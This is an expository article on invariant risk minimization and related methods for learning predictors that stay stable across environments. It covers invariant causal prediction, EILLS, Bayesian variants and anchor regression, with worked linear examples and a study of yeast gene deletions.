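# Invariant Risk Minimization and Learning Predictors That Stay Stable Across Environments

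## Environments, stable correlations and ordinary training

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) is one of a family of methods that train predictors on data from several sources so that they keep working when conditions change. Ordinary training treats all the data as draws from one distribution and uses any correlation that lowers the average error. IRM and related methods compare the sources and try to use only the correlations that are the same in all of them, in the hope that these will stay the same when conditions change again. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) built statistical tests for causes on this idea, and *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) turned it into a training objective for neural networks.

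### Cows, camels and shuffled data

Arjovsky and colleagues introduce the problem with a thought experiment about an image classifier trained to tell cows from camels. In the training photographs, most of the cows stand in green pastures and most of the camels in deserts. The classifier reaches a low training error by labeling green landscapes as cows and beige landscapes as camels, so it fails on easy pictures of cows on a sandy beach.

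Now suppose the photographs come from two countries. In one, 80% of the cows stand on grass; in the other, 90% do. Grass predicts "cow" well in both countries but not equally well, while a cow's shape predicts it equally well in both. The background is called a spurious feature because its relation to the outcome changes between groups of data, and the shape is called an invariant feature. In this data, only the difference between 80% and 90% shows which feature is spurious.

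Pooling the photographs destroys that evidence. Combining two equal sets gives one set with 85% of the cows on grass, and nothing in it shows that the percentage differed between the original sets. Pooling and shuffling is still standard practice, because most learning algorithms are designed for training and test examples from the same distribution, and shuffling ensures that they are. Arjovsky and colleagues give the example of MNIST, a widely used collection of handwritten digits. The original images came from different writers under different conditions, and the compilers of MNIST shuffled them until the training and test sets had similar mixes of writers. This made the two sets more alike but removed the information about what is stable across writers.

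Arjovsky (2019) concedes in his doctoral thesis, *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning*, that the cow example is an easier problem than it looks. Shape goes with the label every time and grass only 90% of the time, so ordinary training would prefer shape if it had unlimited data, even from a single country. The classifier goes wrong because the data are finite and the network has more adjustable parameters than there are training images. In harder problems, such as the three-variable example below, the spurious feature is the better predictor in every training set, so more data of the same sort do not help.

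### Definitions

Write $X$ for the inputs and $Y$ for the outcome. An *environment* $e$ is a group of data collected under one set of conditions, with its own joint distribution $P(X^e, Y^e)$. The *risk* of a predictor $f$ in an environment is its expected loss there, where the loss $\ell$ measures how far a prediction is from the truth:

$$R^e(f) = \mathbb{E}\left[\ell(f(X^e), Y^e)\right]$$

*Empirical risk minimization* (ERM) is the technical name for ordinary training. With training environments $\mathcal{E}_{tr}$ of equal size, it amounts to

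$$\min_f \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{tr}} R^e(f)$$

except that in practice the average loss over the training examples stands in for the expectation. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen (2022), in *From Statistical to Causal Learning*, review the guarantees behind it: given enough data relative to the flexibility of the predictor, a low training error implies a low risk, provided that future examples come from the same distribution as the training examples. The guarantees do not cover a cow on a beach.

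For that case one needs a different yardstick. The *out-of-distribution (OOD) risk* is the worst risk over the set $\mathcal{E}_{all}$ of all environments that the predictor might meet, including unseen ones:

$$R^{OOD}(f) = \max_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{all}} R^e(f)$$

The maximum error across environments is a crude measure because the hardest environment dominates it. Two predictors that do equally badly there get the same score, even if one is much worse everywhere else. Arjovsky admits this, and also says that ERM is essentially the best one can do when the test environments come from the same source as the training environments, the average error is what matters, and one knows nothing else about the problem.

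What belongs in $\mathcal{E}_{all}$ depends on how conditions can change, and causal models supply the language for this. A *structural causal model* gives each variable as a function of its *direct causes* $PA_i$ and a noise term $U_i$:

$$X_i := f_i(PA_i, U_i)$$

An *intervention* replaces one or more of these equations and so creates a new environment. The simplest kind sets a variable to a constant, written $do(X_i := x)$. A *hidden confounder* is an unobserved variable $H$ that enters the equations of both an input and the outcome:

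$$X := f(H, U_X), \qquad Y := g(X, H, U_Y)$$

Schölkopf and von Kügelgen illustrate confounding with a toy example of two genes whose activity correlates equally strongly with a trait. Gene A directly causes the trait. Gene B has no effect on it and correlates with it only because a common cause drives both. The two genes predict the trait equally well as long as nobody intervenes on them. Knocking out gene A reduces the trait, but knocking out gene B leaves it unchanged, so a predictor that relies on gene B is wrong after that knockout.

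### Three variables, two environments

The standard worked example comes from Arjovsky and colleagues. It has a cause $X_1$, an outcome $Y$ and an effect $X_2$:

$$X_1 := N(0, s), \qquad Y := X_1 + N(0, s), \qquad X_2 := Y + N(0, 1)$$

Here $N(0, s)$ is Gaussian noise with mean zero and variance $s$. The two training environments have $s = 10$ and $s = 20$. The task is to predict $Y$ from $X_1$, $X_2$ or both, with squared error as the loss.

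Regressing $Y$ on $X_1$ alone gives the coefficient 1 whatever $s$ is. Regressing on both takes a little more work. Given $X_1$, the outcome has mean $X_1$ and variance $s$, while $X_2$ is a reading of $Y$ with error variance 1. The best estimate weights the two sources by the inverse of their variances, which gives

$$\hat{Y} = \frac{1}{s+1} X_1 + \frac{s}{s+1} X_2$$

| Features used | Coefficients, s = 10 | Coefficients, s = 20 | Risk, s = 10 | Risk, s = 20 |
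|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 20 | 40 |
| X1 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 20 |
| X2 | 0.952 | 0.976 | 0.952 | 0.976 |
| X1 and X2 | 0.091 and 0.909 | 0.048 and 0.952 | 0.909 | 0.952 |

The regression on $X_1$ has more than ten times the training risk of the regression on both variables, but it is the only one of the three regressions whose coefficients do not change across environments.

What ERM does here follows from the risk of a general linear predictor with weight $a$ on $X_1$ and $b$ on $X_2$:

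$$R(a,b) = s\left[(1-a-b)^2 + (1-b)^2\right] + b^2$$

This is linear in $s$, so averaging over the two environments is the same as training in a single environment with $s = 15$. ERM therefore gives $a = 0.0625$ and $b = 0.9375$, which puts almost all the weight on the effect.

An intervention that sets $X_2 := 10^6$ does not change the outcome, since $X_2$ is not among its causes, and the outcome stays within a few units of zero. The ERM predictor, however, predicts about 937,500, and the regressions on both features fitted in each environment separately predict about 909,000 and 952,000. The risk of the predictor $\hat{Y} = X_1$ is unchanged, at 10 or 20 depending on the environment. Even the milder intervention of holding $X_2$ at 0 raises the ERM predictor's risk from 0.92 to about 18.8 when $s = 10$.

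Arjovsky and colleagues let $\mathcal{E}_{all}$ contain every change to the equations of $X_1$ and $X_2$, and every noise variance for $Y$ up to some finite limit. Any nonzero weight on $X_2$ then makes the OOD risk infinite, because $X_2$ can be arbitrarily large. The weight on $X_1$ must be exactly 1 for the same reason, so $\hat{Y} = X_1$ is the only linear predictor with a finite OOD risk.

Which predictor does better depends on that choice of $\mathcal{E}_{all}$, though. If nobody interferes with $X_2$ and only $s$ varies, the ERM predictor beats the stable one whenever $s$ is above roughly 0.88, usually by a wide margin. Giving up that accuracy for stability makes sense only if the unstable relation may break.

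Minimizing the worst risk over the training environments, which takes the definition of OOD risk literally, does not give the stable predictor here. The risk above grows with $s$, so the worst training environment is always the one with $s = 20$, and the minimizer is that environment's own regression, with a weight of 0.952 on $X_2$, slightly more than ERM gives it. Subtracting a baseline from each environment's risk, so that a noisy environment does not dominate, changes little. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, under standard regularity conditions, the solution of any such worst-case problem is also a stationary point of some weighted sum of the training risks. In this example every weighted average is the risk at some $s$ between 10 and 20, so the weight on $X_2$ stays between 0.909 and 0.952. Arjovsky calls this interpolation between the training environments. Getting to $\hat{Y} =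 X_1$ takes extrapolation, which means dropping $X_2$ because its coefficient changes at all between environments.

### Causes and stable relations

*Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues, 2021) uses weather stations in Austria and Switzerland to illustrate why the relation between an outcome and its causes should be the stable one. The two countries have different distributions of altitude, but temperature at a given altitude should be about the same in both because the same physics produces it. The reverse relation, altitude given temperature, depends on both the physics and the distribution of altitudes, so it differs between the countries.

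The general assumption is that a system consists of separate mechanisms, one per equation, and that changing one does not change the others. This is called autonomy or modularity, and Schölkopf and colleagues trace it to the early work of the economist Trygve Haavelmo. Under this assumption, an intervention on any variable other than $Y$ does not change the equation for $Y$, so the distribution of $Y$ given all its direct causes stays the same. Peters and colleagues prove this for linear models without hidden confounders. The set must include all the direct causes, because the relation may shift if one is missing or replaced by an indirect cause.

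Modularity is an assumption of causal models, and data do not guarantee it. *Causality in the human niche* (2025) lists it as a key assumption, without which we would not have the usual rules for computing the effects of interventions. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) needs a version of it for systems that evolve over time, in which the same causal law must hold at every moment. A hospital that redefines a diagnosis, for example, violates modularity because it changes the equation for $Y$ itself.

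Hidden confounders can also break the guarantee. Let the hidden confounder $H$ have variance 1, let $X := H$ plus noise of variance $v$, and let $Y := X + H$ plus noise. The regression of $Y$ on $X$ then has slope $1 + 1/(1+v)$, which is 1.5 in an environment with $v = 1$ and 1.25 in one with $v = 3$. $X$ is a direct cause of $Y$ with a true effect of 1, but its regression coefficient differs between the two environments and is wrong in both.

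The converse inference, from stable to causal, is even less secure. Suppose that in the three-variable example the environments differ only in the variance of $X_1$, while the noise in $Y$ keeps its variance of 10. The regression on both features then has weights of 0.091 and 0.909 in every environment, however many there are. This predictor is perfectly invariant, yet it relies almost entirely on $X_2$, an effect of $Y$. Such data don't show what will happen when somebody sets $X_2$ by hand. If the environments are identical, every subset of the features passes as invariant, as Peters and colleagues point out for Gaussian data. Inferring causes from stability therefore requires assuming that the training environments differ in enough ways to expose each unstable relation.

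A predictor that uses no features can also count as invariant. In the example, $Y$ has mean zero in both environments, so 0 is the best constant prediction in both. This prediction is useless, so a method of this kind has to select for predictive power as well as stability.

### What to hold fixed

"Invariant" can refer to the distribution of the features, $P(\text{features})$; their distribution given the outcome, $P(\text{features} \mid Y)$; or the distribution of the outcome given the features, $P(Y \mid \text{features})$. The three-variable example shows how these differ.

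| Quantity compared | X1, s = 10 and s = 20 | X2, s = 10 and s = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the feature | 10 and 20 | 21 and 41 |
| Variance of the feature given Y | 5 and 10 | 1 and 1 |
| Best prediction of Y from the feature | X1 and X1 | 0.952 X2 and 0.976 X2 |

Domain adaptation uses labelled data from one environment to train a predictor for another, where only unlabelled data are available. Many of its methods look for features with the same distribution in both environments. Neither $X_1$ nor $X_2$ meets this criterion. The criterion can also reduce accuracy when the proportions of outcomes change. Arjovsky and colleagues give an example in which 50% of source cases and 90% of target cases are positive. If the features have the same distribution in both, the classifier labels the same share of cases positive in both. A classifier that is correct on the source therefore labels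 half of the target positive, and its accuracy there is at most 60%, made up of the 50% it labels positive and the 10% that are truly negative. (The paper gives 20%, which appears to be an error.) Ordinary training on the source could have produced a classifier that also works well on the target.

Matching the distribution of the features given the outcome across environments is worse here. This criterion rejects $X_1$ and keeps $X_2$, because $X_2$ is $Y$ plus noise of variance 1 in both training environments. But an intervention can make $X_2$ an unreliable predictor of $Y$.

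The methods that follow are based on the stability of the outcome given the features, the only one of the three criteria that picks out $X_1$. This criterion has a strict and a lenient form. Peters and colleagues require the whole distribution of $Y$ given the features to be the same in every environment. IRM is designed to find features on which one final classifier is optimal in every environment, which under squared error requires only the best prediction to be the same. In the example, the variance of the noise around $\hat{Y} = X_1$ doubles from one environment to the other, so $X_1$ satisfies the lenient form but not the strict one.

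## Yeast gene deletions: testing which predictors are stable

Peters and colleagues turned the strict form of this criterion into a statistical procedure called invariant causal prediction (ICP). It takes data from two or more environments and returns a set of features that, at a confidence level chosen in advance, contains only direct causes of the outcome. The user must know which environment each observation comes from, but not which variables the interventions changed or how. This suits gene experiments, because deleting one gene can unintentionally affect others.

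### Testing every subset

For each subset $S$ of the features, ICP tests the null hypothesis that a single regression fits every environment:

$$H_{0,S}: \quad Y^e = \gamma^\top X^e_S + \varepsilon^e, \qquad \varepsilon^e \sim F, \qquad \varepsilon^e \text{ independent of } X^e_S, \qquad \text{for all } e$$

The coefficients $\gamma$ and the noise distribution $F$ must be the same in all environments. ICP runs this test at level $\alpha$ for every subset of features, including the empty one. Its output $\hat{S}$ is the intersection of the subsets that it cannot reject.

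Peters and colleagues propose two tests. The first takes each environment in turn, fits a regression on all the others and predicts the outcomes in the one left out. If the null hypothesis is true and the noise is Gaussian, a suitably scaled sum of the squared prediction errors follows a known F distribution, so errors that are too large are evidence against the subset. The second test, which is faster but more approximate, fits one regression to the pooled data and checks whether the residuals have the same mean and variance in each environment as in the rest.

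ICP guarantees that $P(\hat{S} \subseteq S^*) \geq 1 - \alpha$, where $S^*$ is the set of direct causes and $\hat{S}$ is the intersection of the sets that the test does not reject. If nobody intervenes on $Y$ and there are no hidden confounders, the null hypothesis is true for $S^*$, so the test rejects $S^*$ with probability at most $\alpha$. When the test does not reject $S^*$, it is one of the intersected sets, so $\hat{S}$ can contain only direct causes. Mistakes about the other subsets can then change which causes ICP finds, but they cannot add a non-cause. ICP therefore needs no correction for multiple testing for this guarantee, even though it may run thousands of tests.

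The guarantee holds trivially when the output is empty. With unlimited data from a single environment, ICP always returns an empty set, because the empty subset passes the test.

### Two features, two environments

Suppose $Y$ is generated by adding noise of variance 1 to $X_1$, and $X_2$ by adding noise of variance $v$ to $Y$. The variance of $X_1$ and $v$ are both 1 in the first environment and both 4 in the second. With unlimited data, the regressions are as follows.

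| Subset | Coefficients, first | Coefficients, second | Residual variance, first | Residual variance, second | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | – | – | 2 | 5 | rejects |
| X1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | accepts |
| X2 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 2.22 | rejects |
| X1 and X2 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | rejects |

Only $\{X_1\}$ survives, so ICP returns $X_1$, the true cause.

If the variance of $X_1$ stays at 1 in both environments and only the noise in $X_2$ changes, the outcome has variance 2 in both, so the empty subset passes along with $\{X_1\}$. These two subsets have no feature in common, so ICP returns no features.

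Suppose instead that only the variance of $X_1$ changes. The accepted subsets are now $\{X_1\}$ and $\{X_1, X_2\}$, since the regression on both features has weights of 0.5 and 0.5 in each environment. As in the earlier example, a stable regression gives weight to $X_2$. ICP still leaves $X_2$ out, because only $X_1$ is in both accepted subsets.

### Which interventions reveal all the causes

Adding environments can only enlarge the set of causes that ICP can identify. For linear Gaussian models, Peters and colleagues prove that the output is the full set of direct causes, given enough data, under any of three conditions:

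- For every feature there is an environment that sets this feature alone to a constant other than its usual mean.
- For every feature there is an environment that changes the noise in this feature alone, by shifting it or by changing its variance.
- There are just two environments, and in the second one the noise in all the features changes at once, by independent random amounts.

The constant in the first condition has to differ from the feature's mean because effects can cancel. Suppose $X_3 := -X_2$ plus noise and $Y := X_2 + X_3$ plus noise, where the noise terms of $X_2$ and $X_3$ have the same distribution. Setting either feature to zero, its usual mean, does not change the distribution of $Y$. The empty subset therefore passes the invariance test, and ICP misses both causes.

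Such cancellations need finely tuned coefficients. When there are no cancellations, far fewer interventions may be enough. If one direct cause is directly influenced by all the others, a single intervention on it is enough to identify the whole set of direct causes. An intervention on an effect of $Y$ only rules that effect out as a cause, as in the example where ICP returned nothing.

Researchers can also make environments out of one dataset by splitting it on a variable that $Y$ does not influence. Peters and colleagues did this with records of 4,739 American pupils to find out what determines whether a pupil earns a bachelor's degree. They split the pupils by whether they lived more or less than 10 miles from a four-year college. Of the 8,192 possible subsets of features, 1,565 passed the invariance test. The 90% confidence interval excluded zero for only two features. A higher achievement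 test score raised the chance of a degree, and having a father without a degree lowered it. Nobody can check these answers by experiment, so the gene data are more informative.

### Predicting the effects of deleted genes

In data published in 2014, Kemmeren and colleagues measured the activity of 6,170 genes in 160 samples of unmodified yeast and in 1,479 strains that each lack one gene. Peters and colleagues treated the unmodified samples as one environment and the deletion strains as the other. They took each gene in turn as the outcome and considered the remaining genes as possible causes.

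To test predictions on data not used to make them, the researchers divided the deletion strains into three parts. When asking whether gene A affects gene B, they used only the two parts that did not include the deletion of A. They also excluded the strain without B, because deleting B is an intervention on the outcome. A prediction counted as correct if the activity of B in the strain without A fell in the top or bottom 1% of its range in unmodified yeast. About 9.2% of all pairs meet this criterion, so random guessing is right about 9.2% of the time.

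Testing every subset of genes was infeasible, since there are about 39 billion subsets of exactly three genes per outcome. The researchers first used boosting, a standard prediction method, to pick ten candidate genes for each outcome, then tested all 176 subsets of at most three candidates. They set $\alpha$ to 0.01 divided by 1,479, required at least one subset to fit well (a p-value above 0.1), and kept only results with a single identified cause.

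Eight predictions passed all these checks, and the held-out deletions confirmed six of them. The competing methods do not measure significance, so the comparison uses the top eight predictions from each method.

| Method | Confirmed, out of 8 |
|---|---|
| ICP, with either test | 6 |
| Causal graph estimated from both kinds of data | 2 |
| Causal graph estimated from unmodified yeast | 2 |
| Correlation in the pooled data | 2 |
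| Correlation in unmodified yeast | 1 |

If the pairs were independent, random guessing would get six or more of the eight right about once in 70,000 attempts, so the result is very unlikely to be luck. The success is narrow, though, because ICP predicted only eight pairs, while about 840,000 of the 9.1 million pairs of a deleted gene and another gene meet the criterion. The check also cannot distinguish direct from indirect effects, whereas ICP is meant to find direct ones. The success rate also depended on the settings. With a different preselection method, five of eight predictions were correct, and with a looser requirement on fit, nine of 21 were. Both rates are still far above the 9.2% expected from random guessing.

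### When the assumptions fail

An intervention on $Y$ changes the relation that ICP relies on. With enough data, every subset then fails the test, and ICP returns no predictors rather than false ones. The simplest remedy is to leave out the environments where $Y$ was intervened on, as in the yeast study. If nobody knows which environments these are, but there are at most $V$ of them, Peters and colleagues suggest accepting a subset if it is invariant across all but some $V$ of the environments. This keeps ICP's guarantee but makes bad subsets harder to reject.

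A change in the noise of $Y$ can lead ICP to report an effect as a cause. In the earlier three-variable example, the variance $s$ of both $X_1$ and the noise in $Y$ goes from 10 to 20. In principle every subset fails here too. But with only 100 observations from each environment, the faster test will usually reject $\{X_1\}$, whose residual variance doubles, and accept both $\{X_2\}$ and $\{X_1, X_2\}$, whose residual variances differ by less than 5%. ICP then reports $X_2$ as a cause, although it is an effect. Requiring that some subset fit well offers little protection, because $\{X_2\}$ does fit well. A criterion that compares only the coefficients helps, and some of the later methods use one.

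Hidden confounders also make the null hypothesis false for the true causes. Peters and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, the output still contains only direct or indirect causes of $Y$, as long as the data contain no independences beyond those that the causal graph implies. They also propose a weaker null hypothesis, which requires $Y - \gamma^\top X$ to have the same distribution in every environment but allows it to depend on $X$. The guarantee also holds under this hypothesis, provided the environments do not change the confounder. However, ordinary regression can no longer find $\gamma$, and a brute-force search takes time exponential in the number of features.

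For a single cause there is sometimes a direct formula. Kivva, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Effect Identification in Heterogeneous Environments from Higher-Order Moments*, study linear models with one cause $X$, one outcome and one hidden confounder, observed in two environments. If only the noise in $X$ changes, and this changes its variance, the true effect is

$$\beta = \frac{\mathbb{E}[X^{(2)}Y^{(2)}] - \mathbb{E}[X^{(1)}Y^{(1)}]}{\mathbb{E}[(X^{(2)})^2] - \mathbb{E}[(X^{(1)})^2]}$$

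In the earlier confounding example, the formula gives $(5 - 3)/(4 - 2) = 1$, which is correct. The confounder contributes the same amount to both environments, so it drops out of the difference.

This depends on knowing what changed. If the noise changed in either $X$ or the confounder, but we don't know which, the effect could have either of two values. Kivva and colleagues prove that the effect cannot be determined if both noises change. Anchor regression aims for predictions that are robust to shifts instead of the exact causal effect.

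### Getting more out of the accepted subsets

Even when its assumptions hold, ICP often finds few causes. Peters and colleagues simulated 1,000 datasets from each of 100 kinds of linear system. ICP selected a false cause in at most about 5% of datasets, in line with its guarantee, while every competing method had an error rate of 40% or more in some systems. But LiNGAM, which exploits non-Gaussian noise, had the highest rate of recovering exactly the right causes in 54 of the 100 systems, compared with 23 for ICP.

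Taking the intersection is what makes ICP so cautious. An alternative is to look for the invariant subset that predicts best. Fan and colleagues did this in 2023 with environment invariant linear least squares (EILLS), which minimizes

$$\sum_{e} \mathbb{E}\left[(Y^e - \beta^\top X^e)^2\right] + \lambda \sum_{j:\, \beta_j \neq 0} \sum_{e} \left(\mathbb{E}\left[X^e_j (Y^e - \beta^\top X^e)\right]\right)^2$$

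The second term is zero only if the residual is uncorrelated with every feature in use in every environment, which means the coefficients are optimal in each environment separately. This condition allows the noise in $Y$ to vary across environments, so a large enough $\lambda$ selects $X_1$ in the example where ICP went wrong.

The three versions of the two-feature example show what EILLS gains and what it risks, again with unlimited data and a large $\lambda$.

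| What changes | Accepted subsets | ICP returns | EILLS selects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of X1, noise in X2 | {X1} | X1 | X1 |
| Noise in X2 only | empty, {X1} | nothing | X1 |
| Variance of X1 only | {X1}, {X1, X2} | X1 | X1 and X2 |

EILLS finds the cause in a case where ICP selects nothing, but it includes an effect in the last case, where ICP does not. The guarantee for EILLS excludes that last case by assumption. Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* that the guarantee assumes any subset containing a spurious feature of this kind has different regression coefficients in at least two environments. Under that condition, EILLS estimates the causal coefficients as accurately, for a given amount of data, as ordinary regression estimates correlations. ICP does not need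 this condition to avoid false claims.

Bayesian methods replace the verdict on each subset with a probability. In *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) start from a prior over subsets $S$ and compute

$$p(S \mid \text{data}) \propto p(S) \prod_{e} \prod_{i} \frac{g(y_{ei} \mid x_{ei,S})}{p_e(y_{ei} \mid x_{ei,S})}$$

where $p_e$ is the distribution of the outcome fitted in environment $e$ alone and $g$ the one fitted to the pooled data. For an invariant subset the two agree and the ratios are close to 1. For any other subset the pooled fit is worse and the product shrinks as data accumulate. The posterior settles on the right subset if there is exactly one invariant subset. If there are two, as when only the noise in $X_2$ changes, the probability stays divided between them, which is at least more informative than an empty set. The price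 is the loss of ICP's error guarantee. Wu and colleagues also developed a fast approximation, which they ran on the yeast data with all 6,169 candidate genes and no preselection, and they report higher accuracy there than with the existing methods.

*Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression* (Zhang, Shen and Zhang, 2026) also models the spurious features. It treats each feature either as a cause of $Y$, with one coefficient shared by all environments, or as dependent on $Y$, with a separate coefficient for each environment. Differences between environments then provide evidence about which role a feature has. But the method assumes that both kinds of relation are linear and Gaussian, and to keep the computation manageable, it treats the spurious features as if they depended on $Y$ alone.

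### The cost of the search

ICP, EILLS and exact Bayesian inference must all search the $2^p$ subsets of $p$ features. ICP can stop early if the empty subset passes, since its output must then be empty. Otherwise, users can limit the size of the subsets or preselect features, as in the yeast study. Preselection may discard a true cause, which weakens the guarantee. If it keeps all the causes with probability $1 - \alpha$, the overall guarantee drops to $1 - 2\alpha$.

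Gu and colleagues prove that finding invariant subsets is NP-hard even in a simplified setting with two environments, linear relations and exactly known variances and covariances, so that there is no sampling error. The task is to decide whether any non-empty subset of predictors has the same nonzero regression coefficients in both environments. The proof translates a standard logic puzzle, 3SAT, into this task. 3SAT asks whether some assignment of true and false to a list of variables satisfies a set of three-part conditions. A fast method for finding invariant subsets would therefore also solve 3SAT quickly, along with a huge class of other problems that most computer scientists believe have no fast solution.

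The hardness result holds even when the data determine the right answer uniquely. It also holds for approximate answers, since no fast algorithm achieves a reasonable prediction error in the worst case. In ordinary feature selection, by contrast, the lasso, which penalizes the absolute size of the coefficients, predicts well with little computation, even without identifying exactly the right features. Real datasets may be easier than the worst case.

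Their own estimator uses this. It adds to the pooled squared error a penalty $\gamma \sum_j w_j |\beta_j|$, where the weight $w_j$ is large if including feature $j$ can make the predictions vary a lot between environments. Computing the weights is fast if the features are related in a sufficiently simple way, but takes exponential time in general. With $\gamma = 0$ the method is ERM, and with a large $\gamma$ it gives the causal coefficients when the conditions hold. Values in between are also useful, because they can keep a feature that helps prediction even if its relationship to the label varies. For example, if 95% of cows stand on grass in one environment and 70% in another, strict invariance discards the background, although using the background would improve predictions wherever the share is above 50%.

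Another response is to search all the subsets more efficiently. *Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Invariant Predictions from Multi-Environment Data* (Zhang, Mazumder and Taeb, 2026) scores each subset by how much its coefficients and risk differ between environments. For each feature, the method then looks for the lowest score among all subsets without that feature. If even that score is too high, every invariant subset must contain the feature, so the feature is a cause. This is the logic of ICP's intersection, applied to one feature at a time. The solver can discard whole groups of subsets without examining each one, and it gives a bound on how far its answer is from the best possible. It can still take exponential time in the worst case.

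Zhang and colleagues report more power than ICP at the same error rate, in simulations and on data from a controlled physical system. They attribute part of the gain to comparing coefficients directly, because ICP's faster test can miss a change in coefficients. For example, if a feature has variance 1 in two equally large environments and its coefficient is 1 in one and 3 in the other, the pooled regression gives 2. The residuals then have the same mean and variance in both environments. But the error control is only approximate in finite samples, and the main version of the method requires linear relations, no hidden confounders and unchanging noise in $Y$.

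### Curves and quantiles

ICP's guarantee does not depend on linearity. The proof still holds if the null hypothesis requires only that the distribution of $Y$ given the features in $S$ be the same in every environment, but it is hard to find a good test of that hypothesis. Heinze-Deml and colleagues developed several in 2018. Fu and Jiang (2026) describe another in *Invariant quantile regression for heterogeneous environments*. Their test uses the pooled data to fit a quantile of the outcome as a function of the features, then checks whether the same fraction of outcomes lies above the fitted curve in every environment. If the curve is the 90th percentile, about 10% of the outcomes should lie above it in each one. These tests do not assume linearity, but they still require a search over subsets of features.

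Fu and Jiang estimate coefficients that are stable at one chosen quantile, using a penalty modelled on EILLS. Their method can find a cause that affects only the extremes of the outcome, such as a drug that leaves the average patient unchanged but makes the worst cases worse. It is also less sensitive to outliers than methods based on squared error. The choice of quantile matters when the noise in $Y$ changes between environments. In the example with $s = 10$ and $s = 20$, the median of $Y$ given $X_1$ is $X_1$ in both environments, so $X_1$ passes at the median. It fails at the 90th percentile, which is about $X_1 + 4.1$ in one environment and $X_1 + 5.7$ in the other. The guarantees assume that the environments differ enough to expose every spurious feature at the chosen quantile, and they apply only to the global minimum of an objective that can have many local minima.

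## Anchor regression and stabilized regression

A predictor that is safe under any change of conditions often predicts poorly when conditions change only a little, as the regression on $X_1$ did in the first three-variable example. Anchor regression lets the user choose how much training accuracy to give up for stability. Stabilized regression still requires stability, but it keeps every feature with a stable relation to the outcome, including features that are not causes.

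### The anchor objective

*Anchor regression* (Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues, 2018) uses an observed variable $A$, called an anchor, that shifts the system from outside. The anchor could be the hospital that treated a patient, the year of a record or the batch of an experiment. It may influence the inputs, the outcome and any hidden confounders, but none of these may influence it. The method requires values of $A$ only for the training data.

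Let $P_A$ be the operation that replaces a variable with its best linear prediction from $A$, and $\mathrm{Id}$ the operation that leaves it unchanged. Anchor regression splits the residual $Y - X^\top b$ into the part that $A$ predicts and the rest, and gives the first part the weight $\gamma$:

$$b^\gamma = \arg\min_b \; \mathbb{E}\left[\left((\mathrm{Id} - P_A)(Y - X^\top b)\right)^2\right] + \gamma \, \mathbb{E}\left[\left(P_A(Y - X^\top b)\right)^2\right]$$

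If $A$ records the hospital, the part of the residual that $A$ predicts is the average residual in each hospital. A large $\gamma$ therefore penalizes a model whose predictions are on average too high in some hospitals and too low in others.

Three values of $\gamma$ give familiar methods:

- With $\gamma = 0$, the differences between hospitals cost nothing. This is the same as removing the influence of $A$ from the inputs and the outcome before the regression, which statisticians call partialling out.
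- With $\gamma = 1$, the two parts add up to the ordinary squared error, so the result is least squares.
- As $\gamma \to \infty$, the residual must become unrelated to $A$. This is instrumental variables regression, a standard way to estimate causal effects despite hidden confounders.

An instrument is a variable that influences $X$, is unrelated to the hidden confounders and affects $Y$ only through $X$. Since the instrument changes $X$ without changing the confounders, any associated change in $Y$ must come through $X$.

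### A worked example

Let the anchor $A$, a hidden confounder $H$ and the two noise terms all have mean 0 and variance 1, and let

$$X := A + H + \varepsilon_X, \qquad Y := X + H + \varepsilon_Y$$

The true effect of $X$ on $Y$ is 1, and $A$ is a valid instrument. The residual is

$$Y - bX = (1-b)A + (2-b)H + (1-b)\varepsilon_X + \varepsilon_Y$$

Only the first term depends on $A$, so the objective is $\gamma(1-b)^2 + (2-b)^2 + (1-b)^2 + 1$. Setting its derivative to zero gives

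$$b^\gamma = \frac{3+\gamma}{2+\gamma}$$

The table gives the expected squared error of each predictor when the variance of $A$ changes after training.

| Method | Coefficient | Variance of A: 0 | 1 (as in training) | 25 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partialling out (γ = 0) | 1.5 | 1.50 | 1.75 | 7.75 | 26.50 |
| Least squares (γ = 1) | 1.333 | 1.56 | 1.67 | 4.33 | 12.67 |
| Anchor regression, γ = 4 | 1.167 | 1.72 | 1.75 | 2.42 | 4.50 |
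| Anchor regression, γ = 25 | 1.037 | 1.93 | 1.93 | 1.96 | 2.07 |
| Instrumental variables (γ → ∞) | 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Instrumental variables regression finds the true effect, and its error is the same whatever the variance of $A$. But least squares predicts better while that variance is below 4, and anchor regression with $\gamma = 25$ predicts better until it reaches 52, though by at most 4%. A milder penalty of $\gamma = 4$ lowers training accuracy by only 5% compared with least squares and removes most of the added error that least squares has at a variance of 25.

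### Worst-case error over bounded shifts

In the table, $\gamma = 25$ is the best choice when the variance of $A$ is 25 times its training value. Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove a general version of this for linear models. Let $v$ be a vector of amounts added to the equations for $X$, $Y$ and $H$, and let $M$ be the matrix of the anchor's effects on those equations. For every $b$, the anchor objective equals

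$$\sup_{v \in C^\gamma} \mathbb{E}_v\left[(Y - X^\top b)^2\right], \qquad C^\gamma = \left\{ v : v v^\top \preceq \gamma \, M \, \mathbb{E}[AA^\top] \, M^\top \right\}$$

The symbol $\preceq$ means that the right side minus the left is a positive semidefinite matrix. So the shift must point in a direction in which the anchor moved the system during training, and its square may be at most $\gamma$ times the mean squared training shift in that direction. With $\gamma = 25$, the predictor minimizes the worst-case error over shifts up to five times the typical training shift.

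The proof uses the fact that the residual in a linear model is a weighted sum of noise terms and shifts. The noise contributes the same amount to the squared error whatever the shift. If $w$ is the vector of weights, a shift $v$ adds $(w^\top v)^2$. The largest value of this term within $C^\gamma$ is $\gamma \, w^\top M \, \mathbb{E}[AA^\top] \, M^\top w$, which is $\gamma$ times the anchor's contribution to the squared error in training.

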